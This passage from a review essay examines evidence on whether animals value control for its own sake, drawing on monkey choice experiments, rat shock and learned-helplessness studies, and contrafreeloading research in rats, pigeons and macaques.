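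Counting significant results could easily miss such a small preference. Over about 480 rounds, a monkey had to pick free choice roughly 54% of the time to reach significance. A monkey with a true preference of 52.5% would reach that threshold only about a quarter of the time.

A more serious problem is that Perdue and colleagues tested only whether a monkey picked free choice more often than chance, so a monkey that avoided it could not count as having a preference. They report that no monkey preferred the replayed order. Yet with the first pair of icons in Experiment 4, a capuchin named Logan picked free choice only 23% of the time (about 112 of 480 rounds). Another capuchin, Nala, picked it 37% of the time with the first pair, 56% with the second and 42% with the third. A two-sided test would show four significant preferences against choosing in this experiment and eight in favour.

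Elsewhere, Perdue and colleagues say more cautiously that no monkey "reliably" preferred not to choose. This is true if "reliably" means across all three pairs of icons, but by that standard no monkey reliably preferred choosing to the replayed order either.

Swings like Nala's suggest that some monkeys liked or disliked particular icons. This wouldn't easily explain why all eleven monkeys favoured free choice over the random order with the third pair, unless they all saw the same icons and liked the same one. But it makes a single monkey's preference with a single pair much less informative, whichever way it goes, and that includes the four rhesus monkeys. All five rhesus monkeys picked free choice more than half the time with the third pair, which would happen by chance one time in 32. However, this was the most favourable of six combinations of species and icon pair.

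Even with the order replayed, the two sides also differed in how many icons the monkey saw. A monkey that chose its own order saw a menu of four icons, then three, two and one, while a monkey that followed the computer's order saw only one at a time. Catania and Sagvolden avoided this kind of imbalance by lighting four keys on both sides. Perdue and colleagues could have similarly shown all the remaining task icons and let only one work.

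The rhesus monkeys selected free choice 50% of the time at the start of Experiment 4 and 58% by the third pair. This rise is the best reason in these data to think that some of them valued choosing itself. They might have kept seeking the menu out of habit, since in Experiment 3 it was the only way to get a preferred order, but such a habit should be strongest at the start and then fade.

Perdue and colleagues reasonably suggest that a weak preference might also reflect the monkeys' comfortable circumstances. The monkeys had enough food and could decide when to work, so an extra choice may have added little to the control they already had. Testing this would require comparing monkeys with different amounts of control over the rest of their day.

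### How a review describes the result

Englund and Cronin write that the monkeys "maintained this preference for choice" when the computer copied their earlier order. They cite the experiment as one of several studies that, in their view, show that choosing is a primary reinforcer, meaning that animals find it rewarding without having to learn its value.

The data don't support a summary this strong. With the first pair of icons, one of eleven monkeys preferred choosing the order to having its own earlier order replayed, and it opted to choose 54% of the time. With later pairs the count rose to four of ten, but mostly different monkeys showed the preference each time. Perdue and colleagues wrote that only some individuals kept the preference and that it was less robust than with the random order. Their closing statement that primates prefer choice goes further.

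The experiment also could not show that choosing is a primary reinforcer, because the youngest monkey was four years old and all of them had already earned pellets by picking from menus. Perdue and colleagues leave open whether the monkeys had learned to value choice or inherited a preference for it.

### Better work on chosen tasks

Monkeys may perform better on tasks they choose, whether or not they seek out chances to choose. Washburn, Hopkins and Rumbaugh (1991), in *Perceived Control in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, let rhesus monkeys pick tasks from a menu, which reappeared after five trials of the chosen task. The monkeys developed stable patterns of choice. In a further experiment, they performed significantly better on tasks they had picked than on identical tasks that the experimenters assigned. The experimenters kept conditions such as time of day, order and variety comparable.

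In *Perceived control, motivation, and task performance in capuchin monkeys* (2007), Beran, Klein and colleagues let capuchins choose only the order of their tasks. Perdue and colleagues report that the capuchins improved on some aspects of some tasks compared with a random or a copied order. Englund and Cronin say only that performance improved, which suggests a broader result. The more aspects researchers measure, the more likely some will improve by chance.

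These experiments did not test whether the monkeys wanted to choose. A monkey might do better on a task it has picked because it picked the task when it was ready for it. Matching the time of day doesn't remove this advantage, because a monkey's readiness can change from one minute to the next. It might also do better because it knows what is coming, in which case the benefit comes from information. Under either explanation, choosing would be useful without being rewarding in itself.

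Better performance under choice can undermine a test of preference, because an animal may choose only to get more food. Suppose a monkey gets 95% of trials right in an order it has chosen and 90% in an order set by the computer. Over sixteen trials, choosing would earn it 15.2 pellets on average instead of 14.4. Perdue and colleagues used easy, well-practised tasks so that the monkeys would almost always succeed under both conditions. This kept the rewards close to equal, but it also left little room for choice to improve performance, as Washburn and colleagues had found it could.

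### Keeping an option from disappearing

Perdue and Brown tested whether capuchins would act to keep an option they didn't much like. As Englund and Cronin describe the experiment, a monkey chose repeatedly between two icons that differed in risk but gave the same reward overall. Each time, the icon it didn't choose shrank a little, and would vanish if the monkey kept ignoring it. Choosing an icon restored it to full size. The monkeys sometimes chose the icon they liked less, which kept it from disappearing.

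This is closer to option value than to enjoyment of choosing. An animal benefits from keeping several alternatives open if its wants or the world may change, even if it doesn't enjoy choosing between them. Outside a laboratory, a food source that is poor today may be the best one available next month. The capuchins may have treated the icon as something they could need later.

The monkeys may also have chosen the shrinking icon for simpler reasons. A shrinking picture attracts attention, and a monkey that likes some variety will pick its less-liked icon now and then whether or not it is shrinking. To rule out variety, an experimenter would have to show that monkeys pick the less-liked icon more often when it shrinks than when it stays the same size. To rule out attention, the experimenter could shrink the icon to the same small size without ever making it vanish. A monkey that wants to keep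 its options open would not need to pick that icon to keep it available.

Both icons gave the same amount of food overall, so the monkeys lost none on average by keeping the second one, and the result doesn't show how much they would give up for it. Munuera and colleagues measured how much people would give up for choice in a second group of 36 participants. The better picture in the free option gave a reward 75% of the time, and the researchers raised the forced option's reward rate until participants no longer favoured free choice, which they estimated happened at 88%. Perdue and Brown's task would allow a similar measurement with capuchins if the less-liked icon gave gradually less food until the monkeys gave it up.

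## Unpleasant and imposed events that animals can control

In the experiments with keys, mazes and icons, animals chose how to get food. A drive for control should also affect how an animal reacts when someone else decides what happens to it. Two experiments from the late 1960s look like evidence of this. When the experimenters were in control, mice undid changes to their surroundings that they often made themselves, and rats escaped from brain stimulation that they had earlier worked to get.

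Researchers have done far more work on whether control protects animals from the harm that shock or noise would otherwise do. It often does, at least in male rats, but this doesn't show that the animals want control.

### Undoing what the experimenter did

Kavanau (1967) reports in *Behavior of captive white-footed mice* that captive mice will run up to 31 kilometres a day in a wheel. Rodents will also run in a motor-driven wheel that they start and stop by pressing levers. But Kavanau's mice tended to undo changes made by the experimenter, such as stopping the wheel after he started it or reversing his changes to the lighting.

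The mice can't have disliked running itself. They may have stopped the wheel simply because they didn't want to run at that moment, rather than because they disliked having running imposed on them. Suppose that a mouse starts the wheel when it wants to run and stops it when it has had enough. Whenever the wheel is still, the mouse probably doesn't want to run. An experimenter who starts the wheel will therefore usually do so when the mouse doesn't want to run, and the mouse will stop it again even if it doesn't care who started it. The same reasoning applies to the light.

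To separate these explanations, the experimenter could start the wheel just as the mouse reached for the lever to start it. A mouse that only wanted to run would then run. If the mouse instead stopped the wheel and restarted it itself, that would be much stronger evidence that it objected to the experimenter's control.

In 1969, Steiner, Beer and Shaffer tried something close to this with rats, which will repeatedly press a lever to send a weak electric current into certain parts of their own brains. The researchers let rats do this, then delivered the stimulation at the same rates the rats had produced earlier, regardless of what the rats did. The rats learned to escape the stimulation.

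This comparison is fairer than Kavanau's because the rats had set the rate themselves. Still, a recording, like the monkeys' replayed task orders, doesn't adjust to changes in what the animal wants. Other experiments found that rats like this kind of stimulation at first but will work to end it once it has lasted more than a second or two. A rat at the lever can pause when the effect becomes unpleasant, but during a replay it gets the next burst whether or not it is ready.

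Rats can predict when the current will come if they press a lever for it, but not if it is replayed to them. Animals prefer rewarding stimulation that follows a signal to the same stimulation without one, so the rats may have escaped the replay because it surprised them. An experimenter could test this by sounding a tone before each replayed burst. If the rats then stopped escaping, they had been escaping because of the surprise, not the loss of control.

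### A choice between escapable and inescapable shock

Few researchers have let animals choose between an unpleasant event they can control and the same event without control. In the email thread *Shocking experiments with rats*, Powers (1995) argued about one such test with Bruce Abbott, the psychologist who had run it.

As Abbott described the experiment, a rat could switch between two conditions. In one, each shock lasted until the rat pressed an escape lever. The rats learned to stay poised over this lever and pressed it so quickly that each rat's shocks averaged only 100 to 300 milliseconds. In the other condition, the lever retracted and each shock lasted a fixed time, such as 100 milliseconds. Abbott took great care to make the amount of shock the same in both. Earlier research suggested that rats find shock less unpleasant when they can control it, so he thought they might make a little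 extra effort to keep the lever.

They didn't. The rats stayed in whichever condition he put them in, and when he switched it, they made no attempt to switch back.

Powers objected that the rats had no control in either condition, because nothing they did reduced the shock they received overall. But by Baratta and colleagues' definition, a rat with the lever did have control, since a shock was more likely to end at a given moment if the rat pressed than if it didn't. The rat couldn't get less shock by choosing the condition with the lever. This was necessary for the test, because if escapable shocks had also been shorter, a preference for them would have shown only that rats dislike shock.

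A better objection is that a rat that had never learned what switching did would also stay put. Rick Marken, who also took part in the exchange, assumed that the rats must have tried switching early on. Rats can learn arrangements like this, since Abbott and his colleagues regularly got them to switch to get a warning before each shock. The rats may also have valued control slightly, but not enough to make up for having to stand ready over a lever. Abbott mentions that a few rats discovered a more effective form of control by rolling onto their backs. So these rats took control when it improved their situation, which the kind offered in his experiment did not do.

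Schuster and Rachlin had reported in 1968 that animals were similarly indifferent between shocks that followed their own responses and shocks that came regardless. These are only two experiments, but neither supports the idea that animals will choose to control an unpleasant event when doing so does not reduce it.

### Rats choose a warning, even at the cost of more shocks

If rats had preferred the escapable shocks, the result would still have been hard to interpret, because an animal that controls an event can usually predict it too, and rats care a great deal about being able to predict events.

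Badia and Culbertson (1972), in *The relative aversiveness of signalled vs unsignalled escapable and inescapable shock*, tested whether rats prefer to be warned of shocks, both with and without control over them. In the first experiment, seven rats could end each shock by pressing a lever. Pressing a different lever added a warning signal before each shock for the next three minutes. In the second experiment, seven rats could choose the signal in the same way but could neither escape nor avoid the shocks. All fourteen rats switched to the signalled condition, and once they had experienced it, they kept pressing to stay there. The rats therefore preferred a warning whether or not they could end the shocks.

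Some rats accepted more shocks to get a warning. Badia, Coker and Harsh (1973), in *Choice of higher density signalled shock over lower density unsignalled shock*, gave four rats inescapable shocks without warning signals and let them switch to signalled shocks for three minutes at a time. All four switched when shocks were equally frequent in both conditions, and also when the signalled shocks came twice as often.

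This makes sense if the rat learns that it is safe when there is no signal. If shocks come at random about once every two minutes, a rat that gets no signals is never safe. If a two-second signal comes before every shock, the rat is safe for the other 118 seconds. Doubling the number of shocks only reduces its safe time to 116 seconds.

Badia, Harsh and colleagues (1976), in *Choice and the dependability of stimuli that predict shock and safety*, tested whether rats wanted the warning or the safety. In one experiment, a signal came before every shock, but the researchers added false alarms until only one signal in fifty led to a shock. The absence of a signal still reliably meant safety. In a second experiment, the researchers made the signs of safety unreliable instead. The rats' choices depended much more on how reliable the signs of safety were than on how accurate the warnings were.

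Safe time doesn't fully explain the preference for signaled shock. A half-second signal would leave a rat slightly more safe time than a two-second one, but Abbott and Badia (1979), in *Choice for signaled over unsignaled shock as a function of signal length*, found that five of six rats did not at first prefer signaled shock to unsignaled shock when the signals lasted half a second or one second. All six strongly preferred it when the signals lasted two seconds, and their preference declined when the researchers shortened the signals again. Perhaps the rats needed more than a second to take in the signal or brace themselves.

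Rats have also had to choose between prediction and control. On one side, a signal announced shocks that the rats could not prevent. On the other, shocks came without warning but only as punishment for a rat's own responses, so the rat could prevent them by not responding. The rats consistently preferred the predictable side, spending most of their time there. If rats have a drive for control, it was not strong enough here to outweigh clear information about when they were safe. Control may still have some value to them, because the two sides also differed in other ways.

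Abbott's test of escapable shock largely avoided the problem of prediction. Shocks came without warning in both conditions, and a shock of fixed length is at least as predictable as one that lasts until the rat reacts. With predictability nearly equal, the rats showed no preference for control.

### Dogs that stopped trying to escape

Research on the benefits of control began by accident. Baratta and colleagues, who include both psychologists behind the classic experiments, describe how graduate students Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier gave dogs 64 trials in which a tone came before a shock. They then put the dogs in a shuttlebox, a box divided by a low hurdle, where a dog could end the shock by jumping to the other side. Untreated dogs learned this easily, but most of the previously shocked dogs never did. The result was the same when the first trials had no tone.

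In 1967, Seligman and Maier tested whether this failure was caused by the shocks themselves or by the dogs' inability to stop them. They compared dogs that could end each shock by pressing a panel with yoked dogs and with dogs that received no shocks. The dogs that had been able to end the shocks later learned to escape in the shuttlebox as well as the unshocked dogs did, while the yoked dogs failed to escape. In another experiment, dogs that experienced escapable shock before inescapable shock also learned to escape, an effect Seligman and Maier called immunization.

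They called the failure to escape *learned helplessness*. According to their original theory, the dog learned that nothing it did affected when the shock ended and expected the same in the shuttlebox, so it had little reason to try. If it did jump and the shock stopped, its earlier learning made it slower to connect the two. Maier and Seligman's later review *Learned Helplessness* (1976) described emotional effects of uncontrollable events as well as effects on motivation and learning.

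In *Learned helplessness in the rat* (1975), the effect depended on how the rats had to escape. Rats that had received inescapable shock failed to learn to escape by jumping up, but so did rats that had received no shock, so this test could not show an effect of control. When escape took three presses of a bar, the unshocked rats did well and the previously shocked rats did not. When it took fewer than three presses, the earlier shocks made no difference.

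Some facts never fitted the theory. The dogs' passivity wore off after two or three days, which is odd if it came from learning, since animals can remember lessons about shock for much longer. Inescapable shock also caused changes that had little to do with expecting to fail, such as disrupted sleep and less interest in other animals. And a second explanation fitted the 1967 experiment equally well. Seligman and Maier had assumed that lack of control did the harm, but the shock itself may have been harmful, and learning to control it may have protected one group of dogs.

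### The revised theory

Maier and Seligman (2016) adopted the second explanation in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*. In their revised theory, passivity is an unlearned reaction to prolonged unpleasant events, but an animal can learn that it has control, and this suppresses the passivity. Baratta and colleagues describe how this works in male rats.

1. Shock excites the *dorsal raphe nucleus*, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons in the rat's brainstem. The signals that excite it are equally strong whether or not the rat can stop the shock.
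2. About a third of these neurons release the chemical messenger serotonin. In one target area, the amygdala, serotonin increases fear. In another, the dorsal periaqueductal gray, it inhibits escape.
3. If turning a wheel ends the shock, a circuit detects the connection. It runs between the prelimbic cortex, which is part of the prefrontal cortex, and two deeper regions, the dorsomedial striatum and the mediodorsal thalamus.
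4. Other neurons in the prelimbic cortex then excite cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus that inhibit its serotonin neurons. The nucleus calms down, and the rat does not become passive.

Without control, the first two steps happen but the last two don't. High serotonin within the nucleus then weakens a mechanism by which its serotonin neurons normally limit their own activity. For the next few days, until the mechanism recovers, these neurons respond too strongly to even mild events. This would explain why the passivity wears off so soon.

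The best evidence for the theory comes from experiments that changed activity in the circuit without changing whether rats had control. Researchers silenced the medial prefrontal cortex, the region that includes the prelimbic cortex, while rats were turning a wheel to end their shocks. The rats learned to turn it as quickly as usual, but later they were as passive as rats without control. In the reverse experiment, researchers used a drug to activate the same region in rats that couldn't stop the shocks, and those rats later escaped well.

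| Rats | Could end the shocks | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Males, untreated | Yes | Escaped well |
| Males, untreated | No | Passive |
| Males, prefrontal region silenced | Yes | Passive |
| Males, prefrontal region activated | No | Escaped well |
| Females, untreated | Yes | Passive |
| Females, dopamine D1 receptors in prelimbic cortex blocked | Yes | Protected |

The original theory could explain why rats with a silenced prefrontal cortex become passive even when they have control, if they don't know they have it and so learn that they have none. The theory doesn't as easily explain why silencing the region made no difference to rats that really had no control, which became passive as usual. If passivity depends on learning in the prefrontal cortex that one's actions are useless, silencing it should have kept these rats from becoming passive. The learning might happen elsewhere in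 the brain, but researchers could also produce the same passivity by activating the serotonin neurons with a drug, in rats that had received no shock to learn from.

The theory also predicts which effects of a shock should be prevented by having control over it. A neighbouring prefrontal region inhibits the amygdala, and experiencing control does reduce learned fear and help it fade. Control doesn't affect rats' freezing at the smell of a predator, a response that the amygdala doesn't regulate.

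Immunization seems to come from lasting changes in the same pathway. Male rats that had been able to control shocks a week earlier coped better after another rat defeated them, even though the two experiences took place on different floors with different experimenters. In another experiment, rats that controlled shocks at 35 days old were still protected 56 days later, as adults. When researchers blocked protein production in the prefrontal cortex after the first experience, control helped at the time but gave no lasting protection.

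Most of this evidence comes from a few laboratories, one of them Maier's own. *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli* (2021) found a similar pattern in people. Participants made fewer attempts to avoid unpleasant tones after repeated exposure to tones they could not control. Their attempts recovered when they gained control in a new setting, and those who changed more had stronger activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This fits the revised theory, but also the original one, because people who had learned that they were helpless could later learn that they had control. It also doesn't show that the prefrontal activity caused the recovery. The rat experiments are more informative about causation because the researchers switched the region on and off.

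Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, reviewed evidence that people and animals who perceive control have more prefrontal activity and less activity in the dorsal raphe nucleus and amygdala. They also link perceived control to greater activity in the ventral striatum, an area involved in reward. Relief at ending something unpleasant might activate the same area, so this activity alone doesn't show that control is enjoyable for its own sake.

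### Female rats get control but not the benefit

For decades, nearly all these experiments used male rats. When Baratta and his colleagues tested females, control did not protect them. Females turned the wheel as effectively as males, but afterwards they were as fearful and as poor at escaping as females that could not end the shocks.

The reason seems to be how the females learned to turn the wheel. In *goal-directed* learning, a rat tracks whether an action makes the outcome more likely, and acts less if the connection weakens. In *habit* learning, it ties the action to a situation and repeats it there even when it no longer achieves anything. Each kind of learning uses a different part of the striatum. During escapable shock, males mainly used the goal-directed system and females the habit system.

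Stress raised dopamine, another chemical messenger, in the prelimbic cortex of both sexes, but the rise was brief in males and lasted throughout the session in females. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor there, the females shifted toward the goal-directed system and control now protected them.

These results may depend on the task. Baratta and colleagues suggest that wheel-turning resembles reward schedules in which responding faster brings little extra reward, and such schedules encourage habits, especially in females. A task in which the outcome depended more directly on effort might give females the same protection as males.

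### Stress hormones, noise and light

Even in males, control protects against only some effects of shock. According to Baratta and colleagues, rats' main stress-hormone system responds as strongly and for as long to shock they can end as to shock they can't. The same is true of many immune responses and of changes in the autonomic nervous system, which regulates involuntary functions such as heart rate.

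In shocked rats, stress hormone levels don't change with control. A 1976 monkey experiment by Hanson, Larson and Snowdon seems to contradict this, because monkeys with a lever to control noise had less cortisol than those without. How to interpret the result depends partly on whether both groups heard the same amount of noise. Englund and Cronin describe the lever as a way to avoid the noise, so the monkeys that had one may have heard less. If the amounts were equal, the difference from rats might be due to the species or to the use of noise instead of shock. Either way, the rat result shows that a stress hormone is not a general measure of whether an animal has control.

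Control may also help with pleasant things. Englund and Cronin report that Buchanan-Smith and Badihi gave captive marmosets extra light or heat and saw improvements in their activity and scent marking, which were greater when the marmosets controlled the light or heat themselves. A marmoset with a switch can warm itself when it is cold and stop when it is warm enough, so it may benefit more from the same amount of heat. Matching the total amount doesn't remove this difficulty, which also arises with replayed brain stimulation.

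Englund and Cronin make a bolder argument from zoo polar bears. When the bears had access to private dens, they played together more and showed less of the repetitive behaviour that often signals poor welfare. Yet they used the dens only 2% more of the time, so Englund and Cronin suggest that the bears benefited from having the choice rather than from the dens themselves. However, even a den that a bear rarely uses could matter a great deal when it wants to get away from noise or another bear. Englund and Cronin also cite minks that spent far more time in nest boxes than in swimming baths but worked much harder to reach the baths. The minks' cortisol rose only when they lost access to the baths.

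### Why a benefit does not establish a desire

*Born to choose* (2010), a review by Leotti and colleagues, describes the need for control as a biological imperative. Part of their reasoning, as Englund and Cronin summarise it, is that control improves an animal's chance of survival, so evolution should have made animals seek it. Learned helplessness is natural evidence to cite for this view, because it seems to show how badly animals fare without control.

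The revised theory suggests another way evolution could have produced the same benefit. A rat that only wants the shock to stop will turn the wheel. Its brain detects that turning the wheel works and reduces the stress response. The rat benefits without having to want control for its own sake. Such a rat might have no interest in a wheel that didn't shorten the shocks, which is roughly how Abbott's rats behaved.

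Rats may try to end a shock even when having control over it doesn't protect them. Males with a silenced prefrontal cortex still turned the wheel, and so did females, though neither group gained any protection from doing so. Ending the shock was evidently enough reason to turn it. Males with an artificially activated prefrontal cortex were protected even when they had no control. None of these experiments measured whether the rats would choose a box with a working wheel over one without, and because the protection can occur without control, it is poor evidence of what they would have chosen.

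Control can also be unpleasant or useless. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1983), James Averill looked back on his review of control over unpleasant events, which covered acting on the event, reducing uncertainty about it, and having a choice among courses of action. He found that each sometimes reduces stress, sometimes increases it and sometimes has no effect. Abbott similarly noted that an airline passenger would be far more anxious landing the plane than leaving it to the pilot. On this view, animals should want control when they expect it to improve the outcome, a learned or calculated preference that doesn't require a drive for control.

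An animal might learn to want control because control has benefited it, but the yoked experiments make this seem difficult. The rats show the benefit later, in a different apparatus, so they would have to connect how they feel then with a wheel they turned earlier. Evolution might have favoured an inherited desire for control because it would not depend on making that connection, though this reasoning is not evidence that it did.

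Abbott's result doesn't rule out such a desire either. His rats received shocks lasting a fraction of a second, while the revised theory concerns prolonged stress. If his shocks were too mild to cause passivity, control could not have protected the rats from it. The relevant test would let rats choose between escapable and inescapable versions of the shocks used in the yoked experiments, with equal warning in both. Including both sexes would be especially informative, because if the desire for control depends on the same circuit as the protection, untreated males should prefer the escapable shocks and untreated females should be indifferent.

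## Working for food when the same food is free

Abbott's rats made no effort to keep a lever that let them end shocks but did not reduce the amount of shock they received. Animals that contrafreeload seem to do the opposite, because they work for food they could get for free.

Neuringer (1969) reported in *Animals respond for food in the presence of free food* that pigeons pecked a disc for grain, and rats pressed a lever for pellets, even though identical food was freely available. He concluded that "the act of producing food can serve as its own motivation". If he was right, this behaviour, called contrafreeloading, is fairly direct evidence that animals value control. But an animal that works for food usually also gets clicks and lights from the feeder, and it may learn something about the food source. It has often practised the work many times before the free food appears.

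### How many animals prefer to work

*A review of researches on animal's "work"* (Mishima, 2016) describes the experiment by Jensen (1963) that started this line of research. Jensen trained 200 rats to press a lever for one pellet per press. He randomly assigned them to six groups, which earned 40, 80, 160, 320, 640 or 1,280 pellets in training. He then put a dish with 250 free pellets in the box and measured how much each rat ate from each source. 44% of the rats got more than half of their food by pressing.

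That is a surprising number of rats, but it also means that most of the rats got at least half of their food from the dish. In *Rats' preference for earned in comparison with free food* (1970), Carder and Berkowitz reported that rats preferred earned food only when the work was light. According to Mishima, their rats preferred the lever when a pellet required one or two presses and the free food when it required ten.

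Other rats preferred free food from the start, including most of those tested by Hothersall, Huey and Thatcher (1973) in *The preference of rats for free or response-produced food*. In one attempt to repeat the earlier results with hungry rats, only 3 of 25 preferred pressing, and the others increasingly favoured the free food as the days went on.

Animals eat some earned food much more often than they prefer it to free food. In *Caged Stumptailed Macaques Voluntarily Work for Ordinary Food*, O'Connor and Reinhardt (1994) gave each of 16 caged macaques 99 biscuits in an open dish and 33 in a puzzle box, where the monkey had to work each biscuit out through a mesh, and watched each monkey for an hour. Four ignored the puzzle. The other twelve ate an average of 59 biscuits each, 51 from the dish and 8 from the puzzle. They spent an average of 182 seconds getting those 8 out, when they could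 have picked up 8 from the dish in about 5 seconds.

O'Connor and Reinhardt conclude that the monkeys were strongly motivated to forage, but the twelve monkeys took only 14% of the biscuits they ate from the puzzle, and none got more than half its food there. The keenest were Jake, who ate 21 biscuits from the puzzle and 23 from the dish, and Bob, who emptied the puzzle but ate 40 biscuits from the dish. Eight of the monkeys first threw all the dish biscuits on the floor, ate many of them, and only then turned to the puzzle. By then, the biscuits left on the floor may have been less appealing. The monkeys also lived alone in small cages with a perch and a stick, so the puzzle may have been the most interesting thing available.

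Some researchers call it contrafreeloading only when an animal gets more than 50% of its food by working. *Contrafreeloading in Starlings* (Bean, Mason and Bateson, 1999) calls this threshold rather arbitrary, but it does separate working for some food from preferring to work for it. An animal that gets 14% of its food by working does something a pure food-maximiser would not, which needs explaining, but it has not shown that it would rather earn its food than be given it.

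The evidence that pigeons prefer to work for food is mixed. Neuringer's pigeons worked for food even when free grain was available. But in *Pigeons Consistently Prefer Easy Over Harder Access to Food* (Anselme, Dreher and Güntürkün, 2018), pigeons given a bowl of plain grain and a bowl of grain covered with sawdust consistently preferred the plain grain. Dopamine makes rodents more willing to work for food, but pramipexole, a drug that stimulates certain dopamine receptors, did not reverse this preference in the pigeons that received it.

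### Hunger, effort and surroundings

*Free food or earned food?* (Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus, 1997) reviews what raises and lowers contrafreeloading. It declines as animals get hungrier and as the earned food takes more effort. It also depends on how much the animal's surroundings change when earned food arrives, for example through clicks and lights. Animals work most when the change is moderate.

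Studies disagree about the effect of hunger. Tarte and Snyder (1972) found that rats deprived of food for longer ate more earned food, while Duncan and Hughes (*Free and operant feeding in domestic fowls*, 1972) found no clear effect in chickens. Tarte and Snyder's result may be less of an exception than it seems, because a hungry rat eats more food overall. If its intake rises from 10 grams, 5 of them earned, to 20 grams, 8 of them earned, it eats more earned food but the earned share falls from 50% to 40%.

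Contrafreeloading could reflect a drive for control even though it declines with hunger and effort. An animal might enjoy producing its own food but stop when it is very hungry or when the food takes ten presses to get. But any mild attraction, including curiosity or a liking for clicks, could decline in the same way. The effects of hunger and effort therefore suggest that animals contrafreeload mostly when they don't badly need food and the work is easy, but they don't show why animals do it.

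Animals from dull surroundings might be more inclined to work for food they could get free. Coburn and Tarte (1976), in *The effect of rearing environments on the contrafreeloading phenomenon in rats*, raised eight rats in enriched or impoverished surroundings for 39 days, then housed them for 25 or 30 days in boxes with both free pellets and a lever. The rats from impoverished surroundings soon learned to press the lever and preferred to get their food that way, while the enriched rats did not learn to press. This fits the idea that animals with little control elsewhere seek it at the lever, but rats from bare cages have also had less to see and hear, so they may find a clicking feeder more interesting. The enriched rats' behavior also doesn't show that they preferred free food, because they may never have learned what the lever did.

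In an earlier experiment by Tarte and colleagues, rats raised in ordinary cages, or in cages with running wheels, earned much of their food. Rats raised with toys and tunnels ate mostly free food, but so did rats raised in cages half the usual size. If dull surroundings create a need for control or stimulation, the rats from the smallest cages should have pressed most. Tarte and colleagues suspected that the difference between the rearing cage and the test box had affected the results.

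### Training and unfamiliar dishes

Jensen's rats had earned between 40 and 1,280 pellets from the lever before the test, but they first encountered the dish during the test. They may have pressed the lever because it was familiar, or because they were wary of the dish. In a 1977 review of the field, Osborne argued that unequal experience with the two food sources can produce a preference for either one.

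An alley experiment shows how strong this effect can be. Rats could run to food through a short alley or one twice as long. Four rats had 60 training runs in each alley, alternating between them. Six others had 45 runs in the short alley, followed by 90 in the long one. All ten then chose between the alleys on 120 runs. The rats with equal training chose the short alley from the beginning, and increasingly often. Those with unequal training took it on only 20% of their first 15 choices, but preferred it in every later block of 15.

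Familiarity explains the second group's choices better than a liking for extra work, which an experimenter who stopped after 15 runs might have inferred. But the long alley was also the one they had used most recently, so the number of runs and their order could each have mattered. The equally trained rats provide better evidence about effort. They avoided the longer run, which gave them more to do but no more control over the food.

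The routine can depend on the taste of the food. When researchers switched to pellets of a different flavour for the test, rats took more of the free food. Perhaps eating a familiar pellet had become a cue to press for the next one. A rat that simply liked producing food would have little reason to lose interest when the flavour changed.

Fear of the dish itself probably matters less. As Mishima describes, Mitchell and colleagues gave rats equal, alternating experience of free and earned food, and the rats then preferred the free food. But Carder and Beckman pointed out that this experience both made the dish familiar and rewarded the rats for eating from it. They trained some rats to press for food with a full dish in the box and others with an empty one. The two groups did not differ significantly when both could eat from a full dish.

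Unequal training also can't explain every case. Mishima lists eleven studies in which animals worked for food despite equal experience with both sources, and Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus note that contrafreeloading occurs without any prior training. They apply the training explanations only to experiments in which animals were trained intensively, including Jensen's.

### Clicks and lights

When a pigeon pecks for grain, its pecking usually has several other effects besides delivering the grain. Wallace and colleagues (1973) tested whether these effects were why pigeons work for grain when they can eat it free, in two experiments that Mishima describes in detail. The first had three stages, with a dish of free grain always in the box.

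1. A peck on the lit key delivered grain. At the same time the feeder lit up and clicked, and the key light and the main light went off. Eating from the free dish changed nothing. The pigeons kept pecking the key.
2. A peck still delivered grain, but the feeder light was already on and the key stayed lit. Now reaching into the free dish produced the click and turned off the main light. Pecking fell almost to zero.
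3. The experimenters restored the first arrangement, and the pigeons pecked again.

The second experiment removed the key. Two dishes held free grain, each with a bulb above it. One bulb was always on, while the other came on when the pigeon reached into the dish below it, along with the click and the change in the main light. The pigeons preferred the dish that reacted to them.

These results are hard to reconcile with Neuringer's conclusion. In the second stage the pigeons could still produce food by pecking, but they stopped doing so. Wallace and colleagues concluded that producing food has no special appeal of its own. Their results are more compatible with a general drive for control, because the pigeons preferred the source where their own actions changed something. To rule out such a drive, the experimenters would have needed a third dish with the same clicks and flashes, coming at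 times the bird could not influence. A pigeon that liked this dish just as much would be attracted to the lights and sounds themselves, while one that preferred the dish that reacted would be attracted to causing them.

Lights can also become rewarding because they have accompanied food. Alferink and colleagues (1973) gradually trained pigeons to peck a red key 300 times for three seconds of food and a light in the feeder. They then left food available all the time, so 300 pecks produced only the light. The birds pecked more slowly but continued in the usual pattern. They often ate from the feeder while its light was off, so they weren't waiting for the light as a signal to eat. When the pecks produced neither food nor light, pecking dropped much further.

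Osborne proposed telling the two kinds of attraction apart by checking whether the experimenters had repeatedly paired the light with food. If so, the light may have acquired its value through learning; otherwise, the animal must like the change itself. Neither kind is always enough to keep animals working. Mishima cites several experiments, including Neuringer's, in which animals did not keep working for sounds and lights without food. These animals wanted their work to produce food. That rules out a simple love of pressing or of clicks, but they may have wanted either to cause food or to find out about it.

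### Whether effort makes food more valuable

Perhaps animals work for food because they value food more after working for it. In *Animals Prefer Reinforcement that Follows Greater Effort* (2013), Zentall describes an experiment from 2000 in which he and his colleagues trained pigeons on two kinds of trial. In one, a single peck at a white key brought up two colours, and pecking the correct colour gave food. In the other, the pigeons had to peck the white key 20 times to bring up a different pair of colours, and pecking the correct one again gave food. When the researchers later offered the two correct colours together, the pigeons chose the 20-peck colour 69.3% of the time.

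The effect also appeared with food locations. Pigeons had to peck 30 times for food from their less preferred feeder and once for food from their preferred feeder. Over training, their preference for the feeder that required more work rose by 20.5%, compared with 0.5% in a control group that made 30 pecks equally often for both feeders. Kacelnik and Marsh found a similar effect in starlings. Most of the birds preferred a colour that had taken 16 flights across the cage to light up over one that had taken 4.

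Zentall explains this as a contrast effect, in which the value of food depends on how much it improves the animal's state. Suppose one peck lowers a pigeon's state from 0 to −1, 20 pecks lower it to −5, and food raises it to 10 either way. The improvement is 11 after one peck and 15 after 20, so the colour that comes just before the larger improvement becomes more attractive.

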